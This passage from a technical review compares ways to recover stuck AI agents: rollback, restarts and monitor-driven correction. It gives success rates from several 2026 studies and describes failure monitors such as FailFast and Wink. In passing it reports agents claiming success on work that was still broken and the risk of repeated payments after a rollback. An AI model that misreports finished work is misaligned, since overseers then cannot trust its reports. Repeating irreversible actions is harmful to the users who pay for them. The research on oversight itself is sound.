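| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| Notes removed | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than an agent with no rollback, which completed 62.2%. Restoring the context but not the files leaves the agent with a clean history but a damaged workspace, a mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues found harmful in their grid-filling experiment. Removing the notes returns the agent to the context in which it made the mistake, where Gumaan's small models were most likely to repeat a failed call.

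MettleBench suits rollback well because its tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as rewriting a repository's history, and the agent gets a signal from the checker when it has failed. Many real tasks provide no such signal. Zhuang and colleagues report only the number of model and tool calls, so it is unknown how many tokens or how much money the extra success required.

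### What the agent may still believe

One MettleBench task shows why the choice of what to remember matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library that reads FITS files, which store astronomical images, and then catalogue a set of files. Six of these were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged so that tests could confirm the library still rejected them. The agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue generator in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

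The agent that could only continue made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of the ten requirements met. The restarting agent recovered the originals every time but lost the finished repairs, and none of its 26 attempts met all ten requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to before it ran the generator and had a note on what the wrong mode does. It kept the repairs, chose the right mode and met all ten requirements.

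Going back changes which of the agent's memories are true, and the answer depends on how far back it goes:

| What the agent remembers | Back to just before the catalogue | Back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong mode overwrites unreadable files | True | True |
| The library in the workspace passes its tests | True | False |
| The six files contain valid images | False | False |
| The workspace contains a catalogue | False | False |

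The first row is a useful test result because it describes how the generator behaves, which restoring files doesn't change. The other rows describe the workspace at one moment. An agent that went back to the start and still believed the second row would skip the repair, and one that still believed the fourth would submit work that no longer exists.

### When, where and what

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a method built around this problem. It involves three separate decisions.

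The first is when to review the run. The agent can request a rollback by giving a reason, but a reviewer, which is another call to the same model, may refuse. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. After each review that lets the run continue, it rates the urgency $\rho$ of the next one from 0 to 1, which sets the number of steps until then:

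$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

With the default limits of 4 and 8 steps, an urgency of 0.75 leads to another review after 5 steps.

The second decision is where to resume. The model first identifies the stretch of the run that probably caused the failure, then compares the checkpoints within it. It should choose the latest checkpoint without the obstacle, since that preserves the most work.

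The third is what to remember. RIR keeps a memory outside the checkpoints that holds the task's objective, facts about how the environment behaves, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the agent's current location, possessions and progress, which come from the restored checkpoint. If an observation depended on an action that has been undone, the agent should treat it as history and check it again. In the FITS example, the memory would record the generator's behaviour as a fact about the environment, and the catalogue's existence as a past milestone at most.

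Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and research questions that need tools (GAIA). The table gives average success rates across the three:

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| LATS | 37.6% | 53.3% | 67.3% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
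| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

LATS did worse than the plain agent with all three models, and GA-Rollback did worse with two. All the methods had a limited number of steps, and exploring branches or going back uses some of them. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback went back about three times per task. RIR went back about once, but it needed about 10 to 13 extra model calls per task for its reviews and other decisions.

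In one ScienceWorld run, rollback helped even though the diagnosis was wrong. The agent had to put a battery in a box in another room, but went to that room without the battery. When it tried to pick up the battery there, the command failed with a message that no known action matched. The agent blamed the command's wording, and RIR's memory recorded the same explanation. The rollback returned the agent to the room with the battery, where the same command worked. Going back far enough fixed the error without the correct explanation, which a corrective note would have needed.

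### Choosing the restore point

That run was lucky in its restore point. In general, a system that can return to any checkpoint has at least as good a best possible strategy as one that can only restart. Yu and colleagues prove this formally, but the proof concerns the best possible choices, not the ones a model will make. Their ScienceWorld results show how much the choice matters:

| Version of RIR | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
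|---|---|---|
| Memory only, no rollback | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Rollback always to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Checkpoint chosen in a single stage | 36.2% | 72.0% |
| Full RIR | 36.7% | 79.7% |

Rolling back to a poorly chosen point was worse than not rolling back for the stronger model, while the method of choosing the point made little difference for the weaker one. Other results also suggest that choosing the right point is hard. Li and colleagues report that GA-Rollback had trouble selecting the step to return to in long household tasks. The frontier models that Rahman and colleagues tested usually failed to identify the exact step where the first mistake occurred.

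A rollback can also reach the right point and still fail. In one household run, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel first, which filled its only hand, and every later attempt to pick something up produced "Nothing happens." RIR's memory recorded that the cloth could not be picked up. Early rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was still holding the towel, because the model choosing the checkpoint counted holding it as progress. The fourth rollback returned to the start, when the hand was empty. The agent picked up the towel again, while the memory still discouraged it from taking the cloth. The agent ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

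Here the memory meant to prevent repetition preserved the false belief after the rollback. In another failed run, the agent read in a recipe that it had to mix paper and red paint. It tried 39 ways of referring to the paper but never used the command "mix". Its 14 rollbacks mostly returned to sensible points, but each new attempt began with the same advice about finding the correct name. Going back also won't remove a fault in the task description or in a plan that the restored context still contains. Partly for this reason, Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that going back would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

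### Effects that a checkpoint cannot restore

GA-Rollback restores a state by resetting the environment and repeating the earlier actions, as does RIR in two of its three test environments. This works in a simulated house, where the same actions lead to the same result, but on a live website, stock and prices may have changed in the meantime. Replay can also take up much of a run. In the red-paper case, it took 68 of the 150 steps. WebRollback avoids replay by loading a stored URL, but that doesn't cancel an order or withdraw a submitted form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some changes can't be reversed.

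File snapshots are also incomplete. If the agent's whole workspace is a code repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the repository's internal history, so commits from the abandoned attempt remain there even after their changes are gone from the files.

The most serious limit of a rollback is that it can cause an agent to repeat actions that affect the outside world. Suppose an agent is booking a hotel room and the harness returns it to step 10. If the agent paid at step 8, a harness that restores the state by replaying the first nine steps will pay again. AgentRewind avoids this by reading those steps from its log. But if the agent paid at step 12, the restored context won't include the payment, so the agent will probably pay again unless a note records it.

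Sorting memories as in the FITS example therefore doesn't work for the hotel. "The receipt is in the folder" and "the room is paid for" both came from steps that the harness removed, but only the first becomes false after the rollback. The agent needs to check with the outside service before it repeats any payment, message or order, because the restored files and context can't show whether it has already gone through.

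## The case for stopping the run and starting afresh

A rollback depends on choosing the right point to return to, and models often choose badly. A restart avoids that choice because the new run begins with only the original task in its context, so nobody has to find or explain the mistake.

Restarting should help whether lock-in happens because errors in the record lead to more errors or because the agent has adopted a wrong belief. A fresh context contains none of the old errors, the belief, or the plans the agent built on it. The new run may also go better by chance. Laban and colleagues found that the same model could do well on an instruction in one conversation and fail badly in another, so one failure doesn't mean the task is beyond the model.

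A restart throws away everything the run got right. It also makes the problem of outside effects worse. If the agent has already paid for a hotel room, the new run's context contains no record of the payment. Restarting is safest when the harness can also reset the environment, as it can with a copy of a code repository.

### How a failed attempt affects the next one

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fresh context helps, using 11 reasoning models and problems in maths, science, code and puzzles. Sometimes the model saw only the problem, and sometimes it also saw one or two wrong solutions from real attempts, with an instruction to check each one before solving the problem.

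| Model and test | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, competition maths (AIME 2025) | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, competition maths (AIME 2025) | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |

The harm was large for most of the open models and much smaller for the strongest models. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's scores on four maths tests ranged from about one point better to about six points worse. Each test had only 10 to 21 problems, so differences of a few points may be noise.

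Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the harm. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the Game of 24, where each solution is a tree of arithmetic operations, so its structure can be compared exactly. Models that had seen the wrong draft wrote solutions closer in structure to it than the ones they wrote without seeing it. When GPT-OSS-20B revised its own answer repeatedly, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving. The Nemotron models that correctly rejected the draft did about as well as with no draft, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft, even when it rejected the draft.

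These results favour restarting partly because of how the experiment was set up. The researchers kept only problems that their reference models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a fresh attempt always had a reasonable chance of success. A fresh start would probably have produced another wrong answer on the 23 questions that Llama 3.1 70B got wrong in all ten of Mehta and Datta's runs. The wrong drafts also contained no tool results or finished work, whereas an agent's failed run often contains some.

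### The classical theory of restarts

Computer scientists studied restarts long before language-model agents. In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman worked out when to restart a Las Vegas algorithm, a randomised program that always gives a correct answer but takes an unpredictable time to find it. Suppose a user stops the program whenever it has run for a time $t$ without finishing, then starts it again with new random choices. If $T$ is the time an uninterrupted run would take, the expected total time is

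$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T, t)]}{P(T \le t)}$$

The numerator is the average time spent on each attempt, and dividing by the chance that an attempt finishes accounts for the repeats. If half of all runs take 10 minutes and the other half take 1,000, a user who never restarts waits 505 minutes on average. A user who restarts every run that hasn't finished after 10 minutes waits an average of 10 / 0.5, or 20 minutes.

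Restarting helps here because a run that hasn't finished after 10 minutes will almost certainly take a very long time. Restarting doesn't help, whatever the cutoff, if a program's chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long it has been running.

When the user knows how running times vary, the best strategy is to restart after the same cutoff every time. For a user who doesn't, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a sequence of cutoffs that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and showed that its expected total time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) studied how to choose one schedule for many problems whose running times differ.

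Several assumptions in the theory of restarting Las Vegas algorithms don't hold for agents. A Las Vegas algorithm is correct whenever it finishes, but an agent can finish with a wrong answer and report success. The theory also assumes that every problem is solvable given enough attempts, while a model may fail the same task every time. In the basic theory, the user knows only how long the program has been running, whereas an overseer can also read the agent's record of its work. A stopped agent may also leave edits and test results that the next run can use, while a stopped Las Vegas run leaves nothing useful.

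One reason to restart is that late steps usually cost more than early ones, because the harness sends the agent's growing history to the model at each step.

### Restarting at a fixed length

The nearest equivalent of a fixed cutoff is a limit on how much text an agent writes. *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) used one while training a 9-billion-parameter search agent through reinforcement learning. When a search engine returns nothing useful, the agent can't easily tell whether its idea is wrong or its query is badly worded, so it may keep rewording a hopeless query for a long time.

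In one experiment, the harness reset any training run in which the agent had written 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. It kept only the standing instructions and the question, and allowed up to three resets per run. Generating the discarded text used computing time, but the model did not learn from that text.

| Benchmark | Trained without resets | Trained with resets |
|---|---|---|
| XBench | 59.8% | 57.5% |
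| WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 40.4% |

The effect on accuracy was mixed, and Nong and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs. The agent trained with resets wrote fewer extremely long responses even in tests where the harness no longer reset it, so training had changed how the agent searches. The experiment doesn't show how often a reset rescues a run that is going badly.

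### Restarting when an agent seems unsure

Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025), in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used a warning sign from the model itself. In their main test, two agents play a guessing game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like and the other knows what ten suspects look like. They exchange messages until the first agent accuses someone. A wrong accusation loses the game, so one false statement can be enough to lose it.

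The monitor looks at the points where an agent names a suspect. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next words, and combines these measures with the number of turns played to estimate the chance of winning. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the harness erases the conversation and the game starts again. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Version | Games won | Average turns |
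|---|---|---|
| No resets | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Up to one reset per agent | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Up to two resets per agent | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Resets triggered by the worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
| Only the uncertain agent's step reset | 56.6% | 20.1 |

The fourth row suggests that most of the gain didn't come from extra turns. Games with the worst monitor lasted almost as long as those with the best monitor and one reset per agent, but their win rate barely rose. The timing of the resets mattered, or at least the choice of which games to restart.

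The last row shows that a reset has to clear the part of the run where the error persists. When the harness reset only the uncertain agent's step, any false statements already in the shared conversation stayed there, and the win rate was no better than with no reset.

Barbi and colleagues also read 50 cases in which the monitor had triggered a reset with Llama 3.1 70B. An agent had shared false information in 48% of them and kept asking about the same suspect in 16%. The researchers found nothing wrong in 24%. Such false alarms do little harm in this game, since a restart loses only a short conversation and the agents have a good chance of winning the next attempt.

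Another experiment tested groups of agents that share a fishing ground. The harness couldn't put caught fish back, so it erased only the latest discussion. With Qwen1.5-110B, the share of groups that kept the fish stock alive for 12 rounds rose from 35% to 55%. This result is inconclusive because there were only 20 games and each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points.

### A monitor and a restart for coding agents

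False alarms do more harm in software repair, where a run can contain an hour of useful work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FailFast to decide when to stop a coding agent, and a restart procedure called RestartSmart that saves some of the agent's work. They tested both on SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 100 steps per run.

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, about one-fiftieth as many as the largest agents it monitored. It reads the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that changed the code. It doesn't need access to the agent's internal probabilities, so it can also monitor closed models.

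To train it, the researchers collected 11 runs on each of 500 problems and kept 100 of the problems for testing. They cut the training runs off at different steps and taught the monitor with three signals:

- whether the run eventually succeeded;
- how far the repair had progressed, measured by replaying the agent's commands in a fresh copy of the code and counting how many of the originally failing target tests now passed;
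- which of two prefixes came from a successful run, where both prefixes were attempts at the same problem at a similar stage.

The training loss combines them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(s, y) + 0.5\,\text{BCE}(\hat{a}, g) + 0.25\left[-\log \sigma(s_+ - s_-)\right]$$

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows when a prediction is confident and wrong. It compares the monitor's success score $s$ with the outcome $y$, and the monitor's progress estimate $\hat{a}$ with the measured progress $g$. The last term penalises the monitor if it doesn't score the successful prefix, $s_+$, well above the failed one, $s_-$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

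A second formula turns the monitor's output into a probability of failure at each step:

$$p_{\text{fail}} = \sigma(w_1 v + w_2 \hat{g} + w_3 \phi + b)$$

Here $v$ is the estimated chance of success, $\hat{g}$ is the estimated progress, and $\phi$ is the share of the 100 steps already used. The weights come from data. A run that has used most of its steps but made little progress gets a high probability of failure.

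The alarm stops a run only when $p_{\text{fail}}$ has exceeded a threshold at a set number of steps, either in total or in a row, and never in the first 20 steps. For each false-positive budget, the researchers chose the settings that caught the most failing runs.

With a strict 5% budget and no restarts, the monitor saved 20.4% of all tokens for Qwen3.6-27B, whose runs it was trained on, and between 14.6% and 16.0% for three other models, including the closed Gemini 3 Flash. For restarts, Wang, Lyu and colleagues used looser budgets of 10% and 25% and trained a separate monitor for each agent. At 25%, the monitor for Qwen3.6-27B caught 68.3% of failing runs, compared with 50.9% for a rule that only counted steps.

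### Offering the old edits to the new run

After an alarm, RestartSmart starts the same model again with a clean repository and none of the old conversation. It offers the old run's code changes as an overlay, a set of edits that the new agent can inspect, apply or remove with a single command. The overlay is off at the start. The prompt includes a warning that the edits may be "a correct fix, an incomplete fix, or a wrong direction", and an instruction to reproduce the bug before trying them.

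An alarm can go off when the agent is halfway through a change. RestartSmart therefore follows the old run until its next edit, and then until five steps have passed without another edit. It leaves out any files that the old agent created.

| Agent (25% false-positive budget) | No intervention | Cold restart | Restart with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
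| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

The cold restart barely helped Qwen3.6-27B because many of the runs the monitor stopped would have succeeded anyway. Based on the paper's percentages, the agent would have succeeded in 333 of the 500 test runs (five on each of the 100 test problems) and failed in 167 if left alone. Of the 194 runs the monitor stopped, 114 (22.8% of all runs) would have failed and 80 (16.0%) would have succeeded.

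| Restart | Failing runs rescued, of 114 | Successful runs lost, of 80 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 23 (20.2%) | 22 (27.5%) | +1 |
| With overlay | 33 (28.9%) | 7 (8.8%) | +26 |

The general rule is

$$\text{net gain} = F r - P l$$

where $F$ is the percentage of all runs that the monitor correctly stops, $P$ is the percentage that it stops by mistake, $r$ is the share of the first group that the restart rescues, and $l$ is the share of the second that it loses. For the overlay, this gives 22.8 × 0.289 − 16.0 × 0.088, or about 5.2 percentage points. For the cold restart, it gives 22.8 × 0.202 − 16.0 × 0.275, or about 0.2.

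The agent would have solved 80 of the 194 stopped tasks by continuing, and it solved 81 after a cold restart. Starting with a fresh context therefore made almost no difference on average, even though a fairly good monitor had picked out these runs as likely failures. Restarting rescued some runs but lost nearly as many that would have succeeded.

Most of the overlay's advantage came from limiting the damage of false alarms. It rescued 10 more failing runs than the cold restart and lost 15 fewer successful ones. When the monitor interrupted a good fix, the new agent still had access to it and often finished the job.

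The overlay also makes an accurate monitor less necessary. At the rescue and loss rates in the table, a cold restart breaks even when about 58% of alarms are correct, compared with about 23% with the overlay. FailFast's alarms were correct 58.8% of the time. These thresholds are rough guides, because a better monitor would stop different runs, which would probably change the rates too. A stricter alarm helped cold restarts a little. With a 10% budget, the gain was 0.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 1.8 for Gemma4-31B and 2.6 for Qwen3.5-9B.

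Part of the gain also comes from letting the old run continue a little longer before stopping it. When the harness cut the old run off immediately and offered whatever edits existed, the new runs lost 18.8% of the would-be successes rather than 8.8%.

The overlay also raised total token use by 43.8%, compared with 18.2% for the cold restart, and the paper doesn't compare the two at equal token use. A user could have used the extra tokens for more cold restarts, but would then have had to choose between the resulting solutions.

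The advantage over a cold restart was statistically significant for Qwen3.6-27B but not for either of the other agents alone. The significance tests treat five runs on the same problem as independent, which probably overstates the certainty. The researchers also tuned the alarm thresholds on the test runs, though a cross-check that used separate data for tuning and testing gave nearly the same results.

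### Why a written summary may not help

A simpler way to save work would be to give the new agent a written summary of the old run. Suppose an agent wrongly decides that a bug is in the date parser and spends 40 steps working on the parser. A model then summarises the run as "The bug is in the date parser; two fixes failed." The new agent receives the conclusion without the test output that might have cast doubt on it. The summarising model also works from the context that misled the agent. Liatrio's *Context management*, a training course from a software consultancy, warns that a summariser doesn't distinguish the mistakes in a messy session from the rest.

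A code change is easier to check, since the new agent can apply it, run the tests and remove it. It can still bias the new agent by showing where the old one thought the bug was, but it doesn't include the argument for looking there.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues say that long summaries locked the new agent into the old reasoning, but none of their published experiments measures this. They cite work on anchoring, the tendency of an early piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. That study, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested numerical guesses. For example, the researchers asked a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked how many it has. They repeated each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and measured the effect as

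$$A = \left| \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}} \right|$$

$A$ is 0 if the anchors don't affect the answers, and 1 if the answers move as far as the anchors do. The researchers counted a question as anchored when $A$ was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant. A second set of questions included an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine.

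Between 22% and 61% of the questions showed anchoring, depending on the model. Reasoning models were least affected, at 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. Asking two smaller models to think carefully did not reduce the effect. The study included no agents or summaries, so it makes the worry about summaries plausible but does not confirm it.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng and colleagues had models rewrite or filter failed drafts before trying again. This improved accuracy, but it stayed below the level of a clean start.

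In other experiments, written lessons helped Reflexion's agents, and AgentRewind did much worse without its notes. Those notes followed a definite failure signal from the environment or a checker, which is more reliable than the agent's own opinion. A note such as "this command overwrites the original files" is worth carrying over, but an untested diagnosis is better left out, or at least marked as a guess.

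### Clearing the context in practice

The companies that make coding agents advise users to restart fairly readily. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, recommends correcting the agent as soon as it goes off track. After two failed corrections on the same issue, the guide recommends clearing the context and writing a more specific prompt that includes what the user has learned.

Anthropic says that a clean session with a better prompt almost always beats a long session full of corrections, but gives no measurements. But in the AgentRewind tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 did worse when it restarted with notes than when it continued. The results may differ because a person who has watched two corrections fail often knows what the first prompt left out. Anthropic's advice is to restart with better instructions, so it offers little support for an automatic restart with the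 same ones.

The guide also recommends having the agent write a detailed specification in one session and carry it out in a fresh one. A separate agent can then review the finished code change without seeing the reasoning behind it, so it has less reason to accept the first agent's assumptions. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* suggests returning to planning when something goes wrong, instead of correcting the agent midway. This is milder than a reset, but if the context still contains a false belief, the new plan may rest on it, as happened with Magentic-One.

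OpenAI officially advises Codex users to keep one conversation per coherent unit of work, according to Vaughan's *The Model Context Window Budget* (2026). Vaughan suggests starting a new conversation for each distinct task, and forking the conversation to try an alternative without cluttering the original. Duke University's *Managing Context in Coding Agent Conversations* gives a more useful sign that a restart is due: Codex keeps referring to an old assumption. It recommends saving the important facts before starting again.

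*Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experimental Codex tool that lets the model open a fresh context window, without a summary, when it judges that the current one is doing more harm than good. This could help an agent that notices it is going in circles. An agent that hasn't noticed its false belief would have no reason to use the tool, so it would still need an outside overseer.

A new session may not be entirely fresh. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Claude Code now saves memories automatically and can share context across sessions. If the agent saves a wrong conclusion as a memory, clearing the conversation won't remove it, and the next run may start with the same mistake.

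## The case for outside correction and human takeover

Rollbacks and restarts discard part of the run. An overseer can instead tell the agent what is wrong or hand the work to a person. This keeps everything the agent has finished, and nobody has to choose a restore point.

The evidence needed to correct an agent is often already in its record. In most of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent acted on it. A new reader of the record has not based any work on the mistaken belief, which is probably why GPT-4 could recognise most of its own false justifications in a new session. A person may also have evidence that the agent lacks. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding conversations, an agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was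 still broken.

Some gaps can't be filled from the record. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. Another agent, building a checkout, needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Old records may settle such questions. If they don't, someone responsible for the business has to decide. Similarly, an agent can be right that a payment is due and still have no authority to make it. A restart doesn't help in these cases, because the new run has the same gap.

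### How automatic correction works

Meta runs a corrector called Wink alongside the coding agent that its developers use. It looks for three kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's instructions, going round in loops, and repeatedly calling tools incorrectly. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) found at least one of these in about 29% of nearly 43,000 production runs.

Every few steps (five in one experiment), the harness sends the whole run so far to a separate model while the agent keeps working. If the model finds a problem, the harness inserts a short list of dos and don'ts, hidden from the user, into the agent's context. For example, an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file is told to use the copy already in its history. The interval between checks limits how often Wink can intervene. Because the agent doesn't wait for the check to finish, advice can arrive after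 it has already recovered.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every step an agent takes, using the task and the last five cycles of reasoning, action and observation. If an action doesn't fit the format the environment requires, the system prompts the agent for a valid replacement. If the agent is repeating itself or making claims that its observations don't support, the system writes a diagnosis and includes up to five lessons from earlier repairs of similar failures. It then examines the next ten cycles and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered. When it finds no failure, it adds nothing to the context.

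*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a run that has already failed, so it combines a restart with correction. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 cheque before closing an account. It left out the amount, so the deposit failed, and it kept repeating the faulty call. When it reflected on the failure, it blamed the account information.

AgentTether turns a failed run into a graph that connects each step to the next and to other steps involving the same data or error. Two detectors pick out unusual steps, and a language model uses those steps to identify the decision that went wrong. The next run starts with guidance based on that diagnosis.

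Many agents soon stop following a single message given at the start. In 173 reruns with only this initial guidance, 71% of agents were still following it at the fifth tool call, and fewer than half were after the thirteenth. The effect of Serval's single reminders faded similarly. AgentTether therefore also checks the rerun after each tool result and before accepting each text reply. It looks for identical repeated calls, drift from the goal, unexpected destructive actions and corrections the agent hasn't made yet. The harness adds its correction to the tool's result or, if the agent is about to finish wrongly, sends it as a user message. To avoid excessive reminders, AgentTether spaces out its interventions, removes duplicates and stops once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

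### How much the corrections achieve

Wink reports that agents recovered in 90.9% of runs with one intervention and 79.1% of runs with several. A language model read the next 15 steps to judge whether the agent had recovered. These figures have no comparison group, and many of the agents would have recovered anyway.

The controlled results are much smaller. In one experiment, the detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it only observed, and in 15.1% when the harness also passed its advice to the agent. Nanda and colleagues then ran a 15-day live trial at a large company, with Wink on for half of the traffic. The share of tool calls that failed was 5.07% with Wink and 5.29% without it. Sessions with Wink also had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers and used 5.3% fewer tokens. These gains are modest, and the trial didn't report whether the finished code was any better.

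Ji and colleagues tested this more directly by copying 200 runs at the moment Sentry was about to give advice about the agent's behaviour. In one copy of each run the agent received the advice, and in the other it continued alone.

| Outcome of 200 paired runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Recovered without advice | 33.5% |
| Recovered with advice | 60.5% |
| Final score higher with advice | 74 pairs |
| Final score the same | 101 pairs |
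| Final score lower with advice | 25 pairs |

A third of the agents recovered without help, so a raw recovery rate can overstate how much the advice helped. Sentry's own verifier judged the recoveries, though human annotators agreed with 81.8% of its verdicts in a sample. The final scores come from the benchmarks, so they are firmer evidence that the advice helped. Sentry was less effective on long tasks. On software repairs, stalled agents recovered in only 34.0% of cases.

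AgentTether's main test used 83 banking tasks that Qwen3.7-max had failed. Each method could rerun a task up to three times:

| Method | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 26.5% |
| Reflexion | 26.5% |
| AgentTether, guidance between runs only | 47.0% |
| AgentTether, with corrections during the rerun | 59.0% |

All four methods used the benchmark's verdict to determine when to stop retrying, so the comparison between them is fair. But an overseer of real work usually wouldn't have that verdict, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use.

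With corrections during the rerun, agents completed 13 tasks they had previously failed and failed three they had previously completed. They received an average of 11.3 interventions in the 13 tasks and 29.3 in the three. In those three, warnings kept appearing around an action that the task required, and the agent sometimes made new plans instead of taking it. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why a corrector needs limits even when its diagnosis is sound.

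### When advice makes an agent worse

SWE-PRM (Gandhi et al., 2025) is an earlier corrector for software agents. It uses a process reward model, which judges the steps of a run and not only its result. The model checks the agent's behaviour against a list of common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, tool loops and failing to stop, and adds written feedback to the agent's prompt. Unlike the FailFast monitor, SWE-PRM has no setting that limits how many runs it interrupts that would have succeeded.

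Wang, Lyu and colleagues reproduced SWE-PRM in 2026 as a comparison for their restart method. They used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, at a cost of 12 to 15 cents per task:

| Agent | Problems solved alone | Solved with SWE-PRM | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | +4.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | −3.2 |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | +0.8 |

Their explanation, which they didn't test directly, is that a much stronger model's guidance helps a weak agent but interrupts a capable agent's reasoning. The 3.2-point drop is also only about 16 runs in 500, and the two larger agents started from similar success rates but moved in opposite directions.

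*Opera* (2026), which describes another critic for coding agents, reports a related pattern with a different explanation. Feedback helped stronger models recover from failure more often than weaker ones, but it also made them fail more often on tasks they would otherwise have completed. This may be because stronger models act on advice more readily, whether it is right or wrong. If so, a capable agent can still benefit from correction, but an unnecessary correction is more likely to harm its work than a weaker agent's.

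Results from Sentry also suggest that unnecessary corrections are the problem. On WebShop, the agent's average reward was 0.170 alone and 0.468 with Sentry. When Ji and colleagues removed Sentry's check on whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136, lower than with no help.

AgentGuard, an older corrector, warns the agent whenever a page stays unchanged. This warning broke a search loop in one task but led to a mistake in a later shopping task. There, the page stayed unchanged because the agent had just selected valid product options. The agent responded to the warning by leaving the page, and bought the item without those options.

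*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) separates the decision to intervene from the wording of the feedback. One part of its system chooses whether to allow the next step, redirect the agent or pause the run. A second part writes the feedback, and training it to write better feedback cannot make the system interrupt more often.

A warning with no diagnosis can be especially harmful. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict failure. On held-out tasks it scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the harness told the agent that failure was likely, up to three times per run. The tests were ALFWorld's household tasks and HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles:

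| Agent | HotPotQA, no warnings | HotPotQA, with warnings | ALFWorld, no warnings | ALFWorld, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 51.3% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 67.3% | 14.7% | 15.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% | 16.1% | 15.3% |

The grid-filling experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues left open whether a warning helps if it doesn't include the right answer. On HotPotQA, such warnings made all three agents perform worse, even though the critic was accurate.

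As with restarts, an intervention has to rescue more runs than it spoils. If it rescues a share $r$ of the tasks the agent would fail alone and spoils a share $d$ of those it would complete, it helps only if the agent's failure rate exceeds $d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, intervention rescued about 12% of Qwen3-8B's failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes. The agent was failing 89% of tasks, above the 82% needed for intervention to help. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before turning on any corrector.

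These results are for bare warnings, which are a crude intervention, so more specific advice might still help. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) takes a middle course by training small critics to advise larger coding agents on strategy while leaving the solution to the agents.

### When to step in

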